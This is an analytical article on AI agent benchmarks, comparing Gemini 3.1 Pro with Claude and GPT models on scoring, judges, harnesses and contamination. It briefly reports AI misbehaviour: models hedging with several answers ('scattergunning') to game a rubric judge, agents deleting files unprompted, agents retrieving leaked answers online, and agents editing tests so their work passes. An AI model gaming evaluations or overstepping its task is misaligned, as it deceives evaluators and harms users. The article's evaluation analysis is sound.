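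The January results allow a rough guess at Gemini 3.1 Pro's missing Pass@8 and Pass^8 scores. For the six commercial models, Pass@8 was 13 to 19 points above Pass@1, and Pass^8 was 10 to 12 points below it. If Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the same pattern, it would have solved 46 to 52% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts and 21 to 24% of them every time. That would make it both more capable and more consistent than Gemini 3 Pro.

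Few attempts failed because the agent ran out of steps. Gemini 3 Pro reached the step limit in 0.1% of its attempts, met no criteria in 46.6% and met only some in 34.9%. Across all models, agents deleted files without being prompted to in 36 of 30,720 attempts. GPT-5.2 made 21 of these attempts and Gemini 3 Pro made two.

### Answers that cover several possibilities

Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost its lead by the time Mercor published *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*, where the newer Google model scored 49.6%. Mercor later announced Claude Opus 5 as the new leader in *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, although its score of 43.5% was about 6 points lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash's earlier score.

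*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), a later post, gives the likely reason. In early July, Mercor discovered that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, which the post calls scattergunning. Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this. The post doesn't name the models, but the removal of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score would explain how Opus 5 took first place with 43.5%.

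Scattergunning worked because the judge checked only whether an answer included the right information. On the KVUE task, an agent could report one ratio based on diluted earnings and another based on undiluted earnings. The judge would find the correct number and mark the criterion as met, even though a banker would still have to work out which ratio to use.

Some of the hedging was reasonable, because some original tasks didn't specify everything an agent needed. If the files don't show whether a valuation should use the mean or median of comparable companies, giving both is a fair way to point out the gap. Mercor therefore had to change the tasks as well as the judge.

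Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, its own version of the benchmark, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at 47.1%, close to Mercor's 49.6%, and the leader, Qwen4 Max, at 59.1%. The agreement on Gemini 3.5 Flash is good evidence that Mercor ran the model properly, but weaker evidence that the model deserved its score, because a second tester using the same rubrics would also reward hedged answers unless it graded them more strictly.

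### What version 1.1 changed

Mercor released version 1.1 of the benchmark on 8 September 2026. Its experts went through the tasks three times and kept 80 from each field. They added missing information to the project files, often in an email or a chat message, so that each question had one correct answer that an agent could find. Mercor also instructed the models not to give several answers and replaced the judge with one that marks a criterion as unmet if the answer to it is hedged.

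The next table compares the two versions. The step limit comes from Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, and the number of runs and the thinking level come from Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*.

| | Original version, January 2026 | Version 1.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 480 | 240 |
| Simulated projects | 33 | 31 |
| Step limit | 250 | 100 |
| Runs per task | 8 | 3 |
| Thinking level | High | Maximum |
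| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Several answers where one is required | Can pass | Fail |

On 354 criteria that Mercor's staff had graded by hand, the stricter judge wrongly failed 8.0% of those that were met, compared with 5.3% for a judge without the new instructions. These were probably harder cases than usual, because the best models have since scored above 80%. If the judge made such errors independently on every criterion, even a perfect agent would pass only about three-quarters of the tasks.

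Version 1.1 also tests whether an agent looks for its firm's conventions on its own. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the emails and messages in 93.1% of its runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%. Bennett and colleagues believe this lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, because it did much better on a task when it searched. Some models searched in one run of a task and not in another, which made their results less consistent. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models, solving 56.3% of the tasks in all four runs compared.

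Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version in September with 68.6%. By November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Gemini 4 Carbon leading with 84.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 80.1%. The margins of error are 4.3 to 4.7 points, so their order is uncertain. The judge for the new version is from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so the two Gemini models' lead is some reassurance that Google's high rank doesn't depend on a Gemini judge. It doesn't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers fared in February.

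The main leaderboard still appears to use Pass@1, although its own page, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, describes the mean share of criteria met as the main ranking measure. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* gives the same 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon as a Pass@1 score, and the 68.6% that Bennett and colleagues report for Fable 5.1 is also Pass@1. Mercor does rank models by the mean in *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*. The mean gives partial credit, so the two measures can differ. In the September banking ranking, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a mean score of 77.1% but passed 71.3% of the tasks.

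### What this means for the February scores

The rise from 33.5% to 84.2% comes from better models, clearer tasks, different rules and a different judge, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much models improved in nine months. Bennett and colleagues found that scores rose overall with the new version, even though hedged answers no longer counted.

They also found that the new judge cut some older models' Pass@1 by more than 20%, even though Mercor had warned the models against hedging. How often Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 hedged in February is unknown. If one hedged much more often than the other, the effect could easily be larger than the 3.7-point gap between them. The old rules could also make scores too low on the underspecified tasks, since a model that chose one reasonable reading would fail if the rubric assumed another.

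In September, Mercor listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, the former leader with 49.6% overall, at 11.9% Pass@1 on banking tasks. Hedging may explain much of the drop, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The 11.9% covers a single field, and it may not come from version 1.1, since Mercor's description still mentions 160 banking tasks.

Faulty tools may also have held the early scores down. *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), by Mercor and the team behind the training software SkyRL, lists problems that Mercor found in a harness equivalent to its own. The presentation tool returned nothing even when it had worked, the PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns, and some Python packages were missing. Fixing these problems and making the harness more forgiving raised a small open model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. If the February runs had the same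 faults, models that relied on the PDF reader would have lost more points than models that wrote their own code to read the files.

### Public tasks and a seller of training data

All 480 original tasks are public, with their rubrics and reference answers, and so are all 240 tasks of version 1.1. Anyone who signs up can download the original set. Mercor forbids training on either version but has no obvious way to enforce this. On the leaderboard's page, Mercor describes the entire dataset as openly available, but in an answer lower down it claims that the full set stays private to keep it out of training data. That answer is probably standard text, because the same words appear in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* and *The AI Productivity Index*, which are about other benchmarks.

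Gemini 3.1 Pro probably hadn't memorised the APEX-Agents tasks, because Mercor published them in January 2026, a year after the model's knowledge cutoff. Memorisation is therefore less likely to have inflated its APEX-Agents score than its SWE-bench Verified score. Models trained later in 2026 had much more opportunity to see the answers.

A developer can also prepare a model for APEX-Agents without using any of its tasks, because Mercor sells similar ones. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* offers 2,620 tasks under the APEX Agents name, most of them in finance, consulting and law. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reported that training on 874 such tasks nearly doubled an open model's score from 3.8%. In the later work with SkyRL, training on 1,928 tasks raised a larger open model's score from 16.1% to 27.3%. None of the training tasks or their projects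 appear in the benchmark.

That 11-point gain is not far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 15-point lead over its predecessor, so training on similar tasks can produce much of such a rise. It is unknown whether Google bought any such tasks. Training on them isn't cheating, and it may well make a model more useful. Most of the improvement in the SkyRL experiment persisted when Mercor switched to a very different harness, and the trained models also did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But a company whose work is less like Mercor's simulated projects should expect a smaller benefit than the score suggests.

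Mercor writes the APEX-Agents tasks, chooses the judge, decides which scores to remove and sells data that can raise them. Developers that want higher scores have a reason to buy that data, so Mercor gains commercially when they compete on the benchmark. It also has business ties with the companies it ranks, including Google, its partner on a separate engineering benchmark. This doesn't obviously favour Gemini over Claude, because Mercor would like to sell to every developer. The tasks, rubrics and harness are public, so outsiders can at least rerun the models and inspect the answers.

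## Other agent tests and why their rankings differ

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on APEX-Agents but fourth of five on GDPval-AA, although both benchmarks give agents professional work. On GDPval-AA, Google listed it with an Elo rating of 1317, against 1633 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1606 for Claude Opus 4.6. For a model rated 316 points below its opponent, the Elo formula gives an expected win rate of

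$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{316/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 6.17} \approx 0.14$$

If a judge compared the models' work on the same tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro would win about 14% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.6, 30% with GPT-5.2 and 67% with its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. These estimates count each tie as half a win.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* of 6 March 2026 scores Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1311 ± 30 and Sonnet 4.6 at 1633 ± 40. Chance can't explain a gap of this size. Allowing for both margins, Gemini's expected win rate against Sonnet is between about 11% and 17%. Gemini ranked 16th on the leaderboard, which lists some models several times at different settings.

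### How GDPval-AA works

OpenAI and professionals from nine industries wrote the 220 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis built its own test around them. In one task, the agent plays a touring band's sound technician and must draw a one-page stage plan as a PDF. The plan must show where the five musicians stand and which microphones, amplifiers and loudspeakers each one needs, and it must include numbered lists of all the inputs and outputs. Some requirements are easy to miss. For example, the drummer sings and so needs a microphone, but doesn't use an in-ear monitor, while the other singers do.

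Every model works in the same harness, Stirrup, with a command line and web access, and submits finished files. A judge model then receives two models' files for the same task, labelled A and B, and picks the submission that responds better to the task or declares a tie. It has no list of criteria. It gets the documents as both text and images, so it can take layout into account. In early 2026 the judge was Gemini 3 Pro. By November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company was drawing the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

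Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings from all the comparisons together. Under the November rules, it mostly pairs models with similar ratings once it has a rough ranking. If it did the same in February, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 were seldom compared directly, and the 14% is largely inferred from their results against other models. In March, the company set GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1000 and rated every other model relative to it, so a rating of 1633 doesn't show that a client would accept the work.

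### The split follows the developer

The next table shows eight models' results on both benchmarks. It leaves out two open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, which scored below 5% on APEX-Agents and have GDPval-AA ratings close to Grok 4's. The APEX-Agents scores come from Google for the first two models and from Vidgen and colleagues for the others. The GDPval-AA ratings come from the March leaderboard.

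| Model | APEX-Agents, Pass@1 | GDPval-AA, Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.5% | 1311 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.8% | 1606 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 1191 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 1462 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 1400 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 1201 |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 1307 |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 988 |

The five non-Google models in the table rank in the same order on both benchmarks: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro also leads the other two Google models on both. The rankings differ in where Google's models place relative to the others, and they already did before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. In January, Gemini 3 Flash led APEX-Agents, ahead of GPT-5.2, despite a GDPval-AA rating about 270 points lower.

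The pattern held in November, after both companies had changed their judges and much else. Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 of APEX-Agents, four points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. Mercor also ranked Google models in the top three places for consulting and the top two for banking. But Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Carbon 14th with 1733, behind Fable 5.2 with 1830 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, with 1866. The gap had shrunk, and Carbon's 97-point deficit to Fable 5.2 implies an expected win rate of 36%. Because the pattern held with a new model and new judges, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one model or one judge.

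### Which explanations have evidence

Differences in effort settings explain little of the gap. Google's models ran at "high" and Claude models at "max", so the Claude models may have had more computation. But on the March leaderboard, Sonnet 4.6 scored 1440 at its weakest listed setting, with reasoning off and effort set to low. That score is 129 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning on, which gives Sonnet 4.6 an expected win rate of 68%.

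Google models graded both APEX-Agents and GDPval-AA in early 2026. If they were biased towards Gemini, its results on both would be too high. Such bias can't explain why Gemini did well on APEX-Agents and badly on GDPval-AA, unless it affected only the rubric grading. The November results count against that, because a DeepSeek model judged version 1.1 of APEX-Agents.

APEX-Agents uses all-or-nothing grading, so an answer that misses one criterion scores the same as an empty one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 66.5% of attempts and Opus 4.6 failed 70.2%, so both must have failed together at least 36.7% of the time. The score ignores which failed answer was more useful, whereas a judge comparing the two documents would still pick a winner. The January results don't support the idea that Claude's failures are better than Gemini's. When Vidgen and colleagues gave partial credit, Gemini 3 Flash still led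 GPT-5.2, by 39.5% to 38.7%, and Opus 4.5 gained only 0.7 points on Gemini 3 Pro.

Most APEX-Agents tasks end in a message, often with a single figure, while every GDPval-AA task ends in a file. The rankings may differ because Google's models are better at finding a figure than at producing a file. On the 58 APEX-Agents tasks that require a file, Gemini 3 Flash's score dropped less than GPT-5.2's, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts, but 58 tasks are too few to show that the difference is real. The APEX-Agents rubrics also mostly check what a file contains, so a plain spreadsheet with the right numbers can pass.

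**Preference for style.** A judge with no criteria may reward a confident tone, attractive slides or length, in which case Claude's lead might be weak evidence that its work was better. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that, on questions with known answers, rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy. Judges that see two answers apparently pick the correct one often enough to put models in the right order. But a stage plan has no single correct answer, and style may count for more when both submissions meet the basic requirements. The finding makes it less likely that Gemini's documents merely looked worse, but doesn't rule it out.

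Agents on GDPval-AA can search the web, and agents on APEX-Agents can't. The two tests also use different harnesses, which can affect scores considerably. On the March leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1201 in Stirrup but 972 in Google's own chatbot, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1400 in Stirrup but 1319 in Anthropic's chatbot. The chatbots may have used other reasoning settings, so the harness may not account for all of these differences.

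Artificial Analysis has run 452 of the 480 APEX-Agents tasks in Stirrup, which is one way to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the harness. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 33.0% in this test, third of 18 models in April. That is 3.2 points higher than its score in Google's table and almost equal to the 33.5% that put Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place. The harness, the maximum effort setting or the missing tasks may explain the gain. A matching result for Gemini 3.1 Pro would show whether it keeps its lead in Stirrup. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked second there in November, which suggests that Stirrup doesn't lower the scores of Google's models in general, although hedged answers may have raised that model's score.

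The rankings may differ because the tests cover different occupations. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, while GDPval-AA's 44 occupations also include shop supervisors and sound technicians. Google's models may be strong in finance and weaker elsewhere. Separate GDPval-AA ratings for each occupation would test this, but they would be very uncertain because its 220 tasks include only about five per occupation.

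The best remaining explanation is that Claude's documents were better in ways that the APEX-Agents rubrics don't cover, such as how complete, clear and usable they were. This fits both the pattern across model generations and the results after the judges changed, but the main reason to accept it is that the alternatives are weak. A direct test would grade the same files both against a rubric and by pairwise comparison. Artificial Analysis has since built a benchmark that does this, AA-Briefcase, which uses the rubric for required content and separate comparisons for depth of analysis and for presentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro is one of its rubric judges. If Google's models matched Claude on the rubric but trailed on the comparisons, the explanation would be much stronger.

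### MCP Atlas

MCP Atlas tests whether an agent can use unfamiliar tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets a model operate other software, such as a calendar, a database or a map service. According to Anthropic, the agent has to find the right tools for the task, call them correctly, recover from errors and combine the results into an accurate answer, often using several services. To plan a delivery, for example, it might look up an order in one service, the address in another and the driving time in a third. An early mistake, such as picking the wrong order, makes the later results wrong too.

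Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 69.2%, followed by Sonnet 4.6 with 61.3% and GPT-5.2 with 60.6%. Opus 4.6 came fourth with 59.5% at maximum effort. Anthropic used that score in its main table to avoid choosing the most flattering setting. At high effort, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7%, which would have put it second, 6.5 points behind Gemini. Its maximum-effort score was also lower than the older Opus 4.5's 62.3%. By 23 April, Gemini had lost first place. Doroshenko listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 75.3%, second among 15 models.

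### τ²-bench

τ²-bench, from the company Sierra, tests customer service. Another program plays the customer, and the agent has to solve the customer's problem while following the company's rules. In the retail part it handles orders and returns. In the telecom part it also has to guide the customer through steps that only the customer can take, such as changing a setting on a phone. An agent can fail by misunderstanding the problem, by breaking a rule to please the customer or by giving poor instructions. There is an airline part too, but Anthropic leaves it out of its results because the benchmark had not yet dealt with loopholes in the airline's rules.

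On the retail tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro came third with 90.8%, 1.1 points behind Opus 4.6 and 5.5 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. On the telecom tasks it tied with Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, and all five models in Google's table scored at least 97.9%. High telecom scores no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. In April, GLM-4.7-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z AI, led the 381 models on Artificial Analysis's version of the test with 98.8%, according to Doroshenko. On the March GDPval-AA leaderboard, GLM-4.7-Flash had a rating of 875, which means a judge would prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents in about 92% of comparisons. A tie at the top of the telecom test is not evidence that two models are equally good at customer service, though the test can still show that a model is bad at it.

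### BrowseComp and answers on the web

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. The agent searches the web, follows clues across pages and gives a short answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9%, compared with 84.0% for Opus 4.6 and 74.7% for Sonnet 4.6. It gained 26.7 percentage points over Gemini 3 Pro, more than on any other coding or agent test in Google's table.

An agent with live web access can find a benchmark's questions and answers online, because researchers discuss the questions in papers and programmers copy test files to public websites. If the agent searches for the wording of a question, it may land on a page that gives the answer and skip the research the question was meant to require. An early knowledge cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the agent can find the answer during the test even if the model never saw it in training. Testers can block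 pages known to contain answers and search the records of each run for signs of copying, but new pages with the answers keep appearing.

Anthropic did both and still missed the three answers that led it to correct Opus 4.6's score to 83.73% in March. It marked them wrong without rerunning the questions. In another setup, where one copy of the model divided each question among several others, an improved check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaking pages blocked, and the model got eight of the 11 right. The model can therefore find a leaked answer without needing it, so marking all three answers wrong in the first setup may have been slightly too strict.

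With the corrected figure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is about 2.2 points, or 27 questions. Whether leaks contributed to that lead depends on how Google filtered its own run. Google says it used a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, another test with web search, but its BrowseComp row lists only the tools (search, Python and browsing). Anthropic's three questions got past an existing check, so a run with no check would probably contain more of them.

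The test conditions are at least as important as the leaks. Anthropic let Opus 4.6 use up to 10 million tokens per question and found that the score rose meaningfully as the limit increased from 1 million. The setup with several copies of the model reached 86.57% after the correction, 0.7 points above Gemini. Anthropic also switched thinking off for BrowseComp because Opus 4.6 did better without it, but Google's table lists the result under "Thinking (Max)". Because the runs differ in so many ways, a gap of about two points is weak evidence that Gemini was better at research.

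### What a single score would hide

All these tests require an agent to choose actions, read the results and keep track of a goal over many steps. They have less in common beyond that, as the table shows. The table's last column gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's score minus Opus 4.6's, using the scores in Google's table.

| Benchmark | What the agent delivers | Particular difficulty | Gemini 3.1 Pro minus Opus 4.6 |
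|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Usually a short answer | Finding facts in a project's files | +3.7 points |
| GDPval-AA | Finished documents | Producing work that a judge prefers | −289 Elo |
| MCP Atlas | An answer based on several tools | Choosing and combining unfamiliar tools | +9.7 points |
| τ²-bench Retail | A settled customer request | Following company rules in conversation | −1.1 points |
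| τ²-bench Telecom | A repaired service | Guiding a customer step by step | 0 |
| BrowseComp | One fact | Long web searches | +1.9 points |

In this table, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on tests where the agent has to find or work out a definite answer, and worst on tests where it has to produce a complete piece of work. The results are therefore more encouraging for someone who wants an agent to look up figures across several systems than for someone who wants reports to send to clients.

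Any single score for "agentic ability" depends on how much weight each of these uses gets, and the weights can change which model ranks first. A plain average of the five percentage rows gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.7% and Opus 4.6 72.9%, and most of that lead comes from MCP Atlas. Adding GDPval-AA as a sixth row, using each model's expected win rate against the other (16% for Gemini, 84% for Opus), gives Gemini 65.8% and Opus 74.8%. Both averages are valid, but they don't show that the two models are good at different things.

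Artificial Analysis's own index has the same problem. In February it combined ten benchmarks, including GDPval-AA, τ²-bench Telecom, and tests of science and factual knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 57 points, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 53 and Sonnet 4.6 with 51, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A company using this index to choose a model for writing reports would have picked Gemini over Sonnet 4.6, even though a judge would have preferred Sonnet's documents about six times out of seven.

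## Independent re-runs and unseen tasks

Google and Anthropic each chose the harness, prompt and effort setting for their own SWE-bench Verified scores. Outside testers have since run both companies' models in the same harness, which removes some of those differences. Others have tested the models on tasks published too late for the answers to have been in their training data.

### The same 500 tasks in one harness

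Epoch AI uses a short prompt, close to the SWE-bench team's own. Its harness offers a command line and two file editors, one in Anthropic's format and one in OpenAI's, which other developers often adopt. The token budget is 2 million, plus 20 million reread from a cache, and in practice only models stuck in a loop run out. Epoch AI tells models not to change the tests, to prevent unfair failures. A model might reasonably rename a function and update the visible tests to match, but the hidden tests would still call the old name and fail.

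In this setup Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 73%, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. If Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got different results on a tenth of the tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be 1.4 points, and Opus's 3-point lead would be about two standard errors. The exact gap before rounding could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 76% is 4.6 points below Google's figure. The 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out can't explain the gap, because solving all of them would only have brought the model to about 77% of the full 500. The remaining possible explanations are the harness, the thinking level and chance. The harness clearly matters. Epoch AI overhauled its own on 12 February 2026, a week before Gemini 3.1 Pro's release, and also changed the task environments and token limits. When it then reran the main models,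 their scores rose significantly although the models hadn't changed. An outsider's lower score may therefore reflect a weaker setup, and is not by itself evidence that the developer exaggerated.

The SWE-bench team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that offers only a command line. It published new results on 19 February, the day Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the model is missing from the chart that Willison copied. Vals AI uses the same harness and did test Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows all three sets of results as percentages beside the developers' own, with the thinking level where the source lists one.

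| Model | Developer's report | Epoch AI | SWE-bench team | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harness* | *Developer's choice* | *Command line and editors* | *mini-SWE-agent* | *mini-SWE-agent* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 (high) | 76 | — | 78.8 (high) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 (max) | 79 | 75.6 | 78.2 (thinking on) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | — | — | — | 78.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 (max) | — | — | 77.4 |
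| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | — | 76.8 (high) | 76.4 (thinking on) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 (high) | 73 | — | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 (xhigh) | — | 72.8 (high) | 75.8 |

Nearly every model scored lower in independent re-runs than in its developer's own tests. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, by 4.2 points in Vals AI's run and 7.2 in the SWE-bench team's, perhaps because both used a lower thinking level than OpenAI did. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only 1.8 points in Vals AI's run, where it solved three more tasks than Opus 4.6.

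Vals AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (02/26)* (2026) gives the model's margin of error as ±1.83 points. That equals the standard error of one pass over 500 tasks at this success rate, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Vals AI's results therefore can't distinguish Gemini 3.1 Pro from Opus 4.6 any better than the developers' own figures could.

Testers who use the same harness can also get different results. Vals AI and the SWE-bench team both used mini-SWE-agent, but Vals AI's scores were 2.6 points higher for Opus 4.6 and 3.0 points higher for GPT-5.2. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes software for running many agent benchmarks in one system, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 75.0% with Terminus-2 and 73.3% with Claude Code. Independent scores for Opus 4.6 therefore range from 73.3% to 79%, a wider range than the five leading models span in the developers' reports.

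The independent runs support the near-tie between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Opus led by 3 points in Epoch AI's run, and Gemini led by 0.6 in Vals AI's. On average, Opus leads by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The runs weaken the case for GPT-5.2, which scored 3 points below Gemini in Vals AI's run.

Vals AI has since stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models because the scores have saturated. On its final list, from 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro is 29th of 88 entries.

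### Bugs from February 2026

Running the same tasks again can't remove the effect of memory, because a model that has seen a fix can recall it in any harness. SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, tries to avoid the problem by collecting new bugs continuously. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe how the collection works:

1. A program searches public records of GitHub activity for resolved issues in Python projects, together with the pull requests that fixed them. It keeps a fix only if it comes with tests and changes between 1 and 15 files. Of about 450,000 pull requests, about 153,400 were left.
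2. A language model reads each project's documentation and writes instructions for installing it. If the installation fails, the model reads the error messages and tries again. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
3. The program runs the tests before and after the original fix. It keeps the task if at least one test fails before the fix, all such tests pass after it, and no other test breaks.
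4. Another language model, trained on the human reviews from SWE-bench Verified, labels how clear the issue is, how hard the task is, and whether the tests are fair.

Because no human reviews each task, some may be impossible. The labels on test fairness were right for only 67% of the examples that Badertdinov and colleagues held back for checking, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. In February 2026, Nebius began giving the agent, in some tasks, the names and descriptions of any functions that the tests call directly. This guards against one fault that OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified, and would have saved an agent from guessing `get_annotation` in the pylint task.

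The date of each issue determines whether a model could have been trained on it. SWE-rebench compares this date with the model's release date and flags results that include older tasks. The release date is a safer dividing line than the knowledge cutoff because, as *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out, a cutoff usually describes only the text used in the first stage of training, and a developer can add newer material in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cutoff of January 2025 therefore doesn't rule out training on material from the following year.

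SWE-rebench (2026) tested the models on 57 tasks from February 2026, running each model five times in the same harness. Some tasks predate the models' releases by a few days or weeks, which left developers little time to train on them. The table compares the results with Vals AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified. The margins are standard errors across runs.

| Rank | Model | SWE-rebench, February | Solved at least once in five runs | SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI | Fall in points |
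|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% ± 0.7 | 70.2% | 78.2% | 12.9 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 (medium) | 64.4% ± 1.9 | 73.7% | 75.8% | 11.4 |
| 3 | GLM-5 | 62.8% ± 0.9 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 8.6 |
| 5 | GPT-5.4 (medium) | 62.8% ± 1.8 | 70.2% | 78.2% | 15.4 |
| 7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% ± 0.8 | 75.4% | 78.8% | 16.5 |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% ± 1.5 | 73.7% | 67.6% | 6.7 |
| 9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% ± 0.9 | 70.2% | 77.4% | 16.7 |
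| 19 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.2% ± 1.3 | 62.5% | 78.0% | 19.8 |
| 26 | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% ± 1.1 | 68.4% | 75.0% | 22.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came seventh, 3.0 points behind Opus 4.6, but it solved 43 of the 57 tasks at least once, more than any other model (Opus solved 40). It also cost less, at $0.66 per task against $1.12 for Opus.

The ranking is less certain than the table's margins make it look, because those margins leave out the data noise from having only 57 tasks. If Gemini and Opus disagree on a tenth of the tasks, the standard error of their gap is 4.2 points, which is larger than the gap itself. Opus's lead is fewer than two tasks per run, and all nine models except perhaps the last two could rank first.

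Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 3.6 points more than Opus's, a difference of about two tasks that could easily be due to chance. It fell by almost the same amount as Sonnet 4.6's. The results on fresh bugs therefore give no good reason to think that Gemini's score on SWE-bench Verified depended more on memory than the Claude models' scores did, but 57 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

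More tasks would help. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the collection to 20 programming languages and provides 32,079 tasks based on issues. But it offers those tasks for training as well as testing, so only tasks newer than a model are safe for testing it.

### How much difficulty varies between fresh sets

It would be natural to blame memory for the whole fall from about 78% to about 62%. SWE-rebench's own results from the month before are a warning against this. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists the scores for January's tasks, which were also new:

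| Model | January tasks | February tasks | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 65.3% | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 20.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | 17.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 20.6 |

The same models gained 12 to 21 points in a month. Memorization is an unlikely cause, because both sets of tasks were new. The February tasks may have been easier, and Nebius had also made its harness less demanding by removing an 80-step limit and adding the function names. Changes in tasks and test conditions can evidently move scores by as much as the drop in scores from SWE-bench Verified.

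Badertdinov and colleagues found better evidence of memorization by comparing two versions of one model. On SWE-bench Verified, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% and the December 2024 version 35.2%. On fresh tasks from March and April 2025, the newer version scored 21.3% and the older one 21.9%. Harder tasks would lower both scores but wouldn't obviously erase the newer version's lead. Badertdinov and colleagues concluded only that contamination was possible, which is sensible because a small set of fresh tasks could miss a real improvement of 4.5 points.

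### Mercor's new Terminal-Bench tasks

Mercor has tested later models on new tasks for several public benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, its experts wrote 99 tasks to go with the 89 public ones. Mercor runs each model three times in the Terminus-2 harness at maximum effort, with a limit of three hours per task. Mercor lists both scores for three of the five leading models:

| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Fall in points |
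|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.5% | 47.5% | 36.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.4% | 45.8% | 39.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 84.6% | 45.5% | 39.1 |

A fall of 36 points or more would be alarming if the new tasks were as hard as the old ones, but Mercor's account of its methods, which covers the harness, the number of runs and the limits, describes no procedure for matching difficulty. Its results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, are evidence that difficulty can differ a great deal. Models scored higher on Mercor's new questions than on the public ones. Claude Opus 5 rose from 52.0% to 61.0% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 44.9% to 70.7%. Memorizing the public questions can't explain higher scores on the new ones, so the new questions must be easier, or the old ones must have more errors in their answer key.

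If experts can accidentally write a task set that is much easier than the original, they can also accidentally write one that is much harder. Harder tasks would explain why the three models' scores fell by similar amounts on Terminal-Bench, but the scores could also have fallen this way if all three developers had trained on similar copies of the public tasks.

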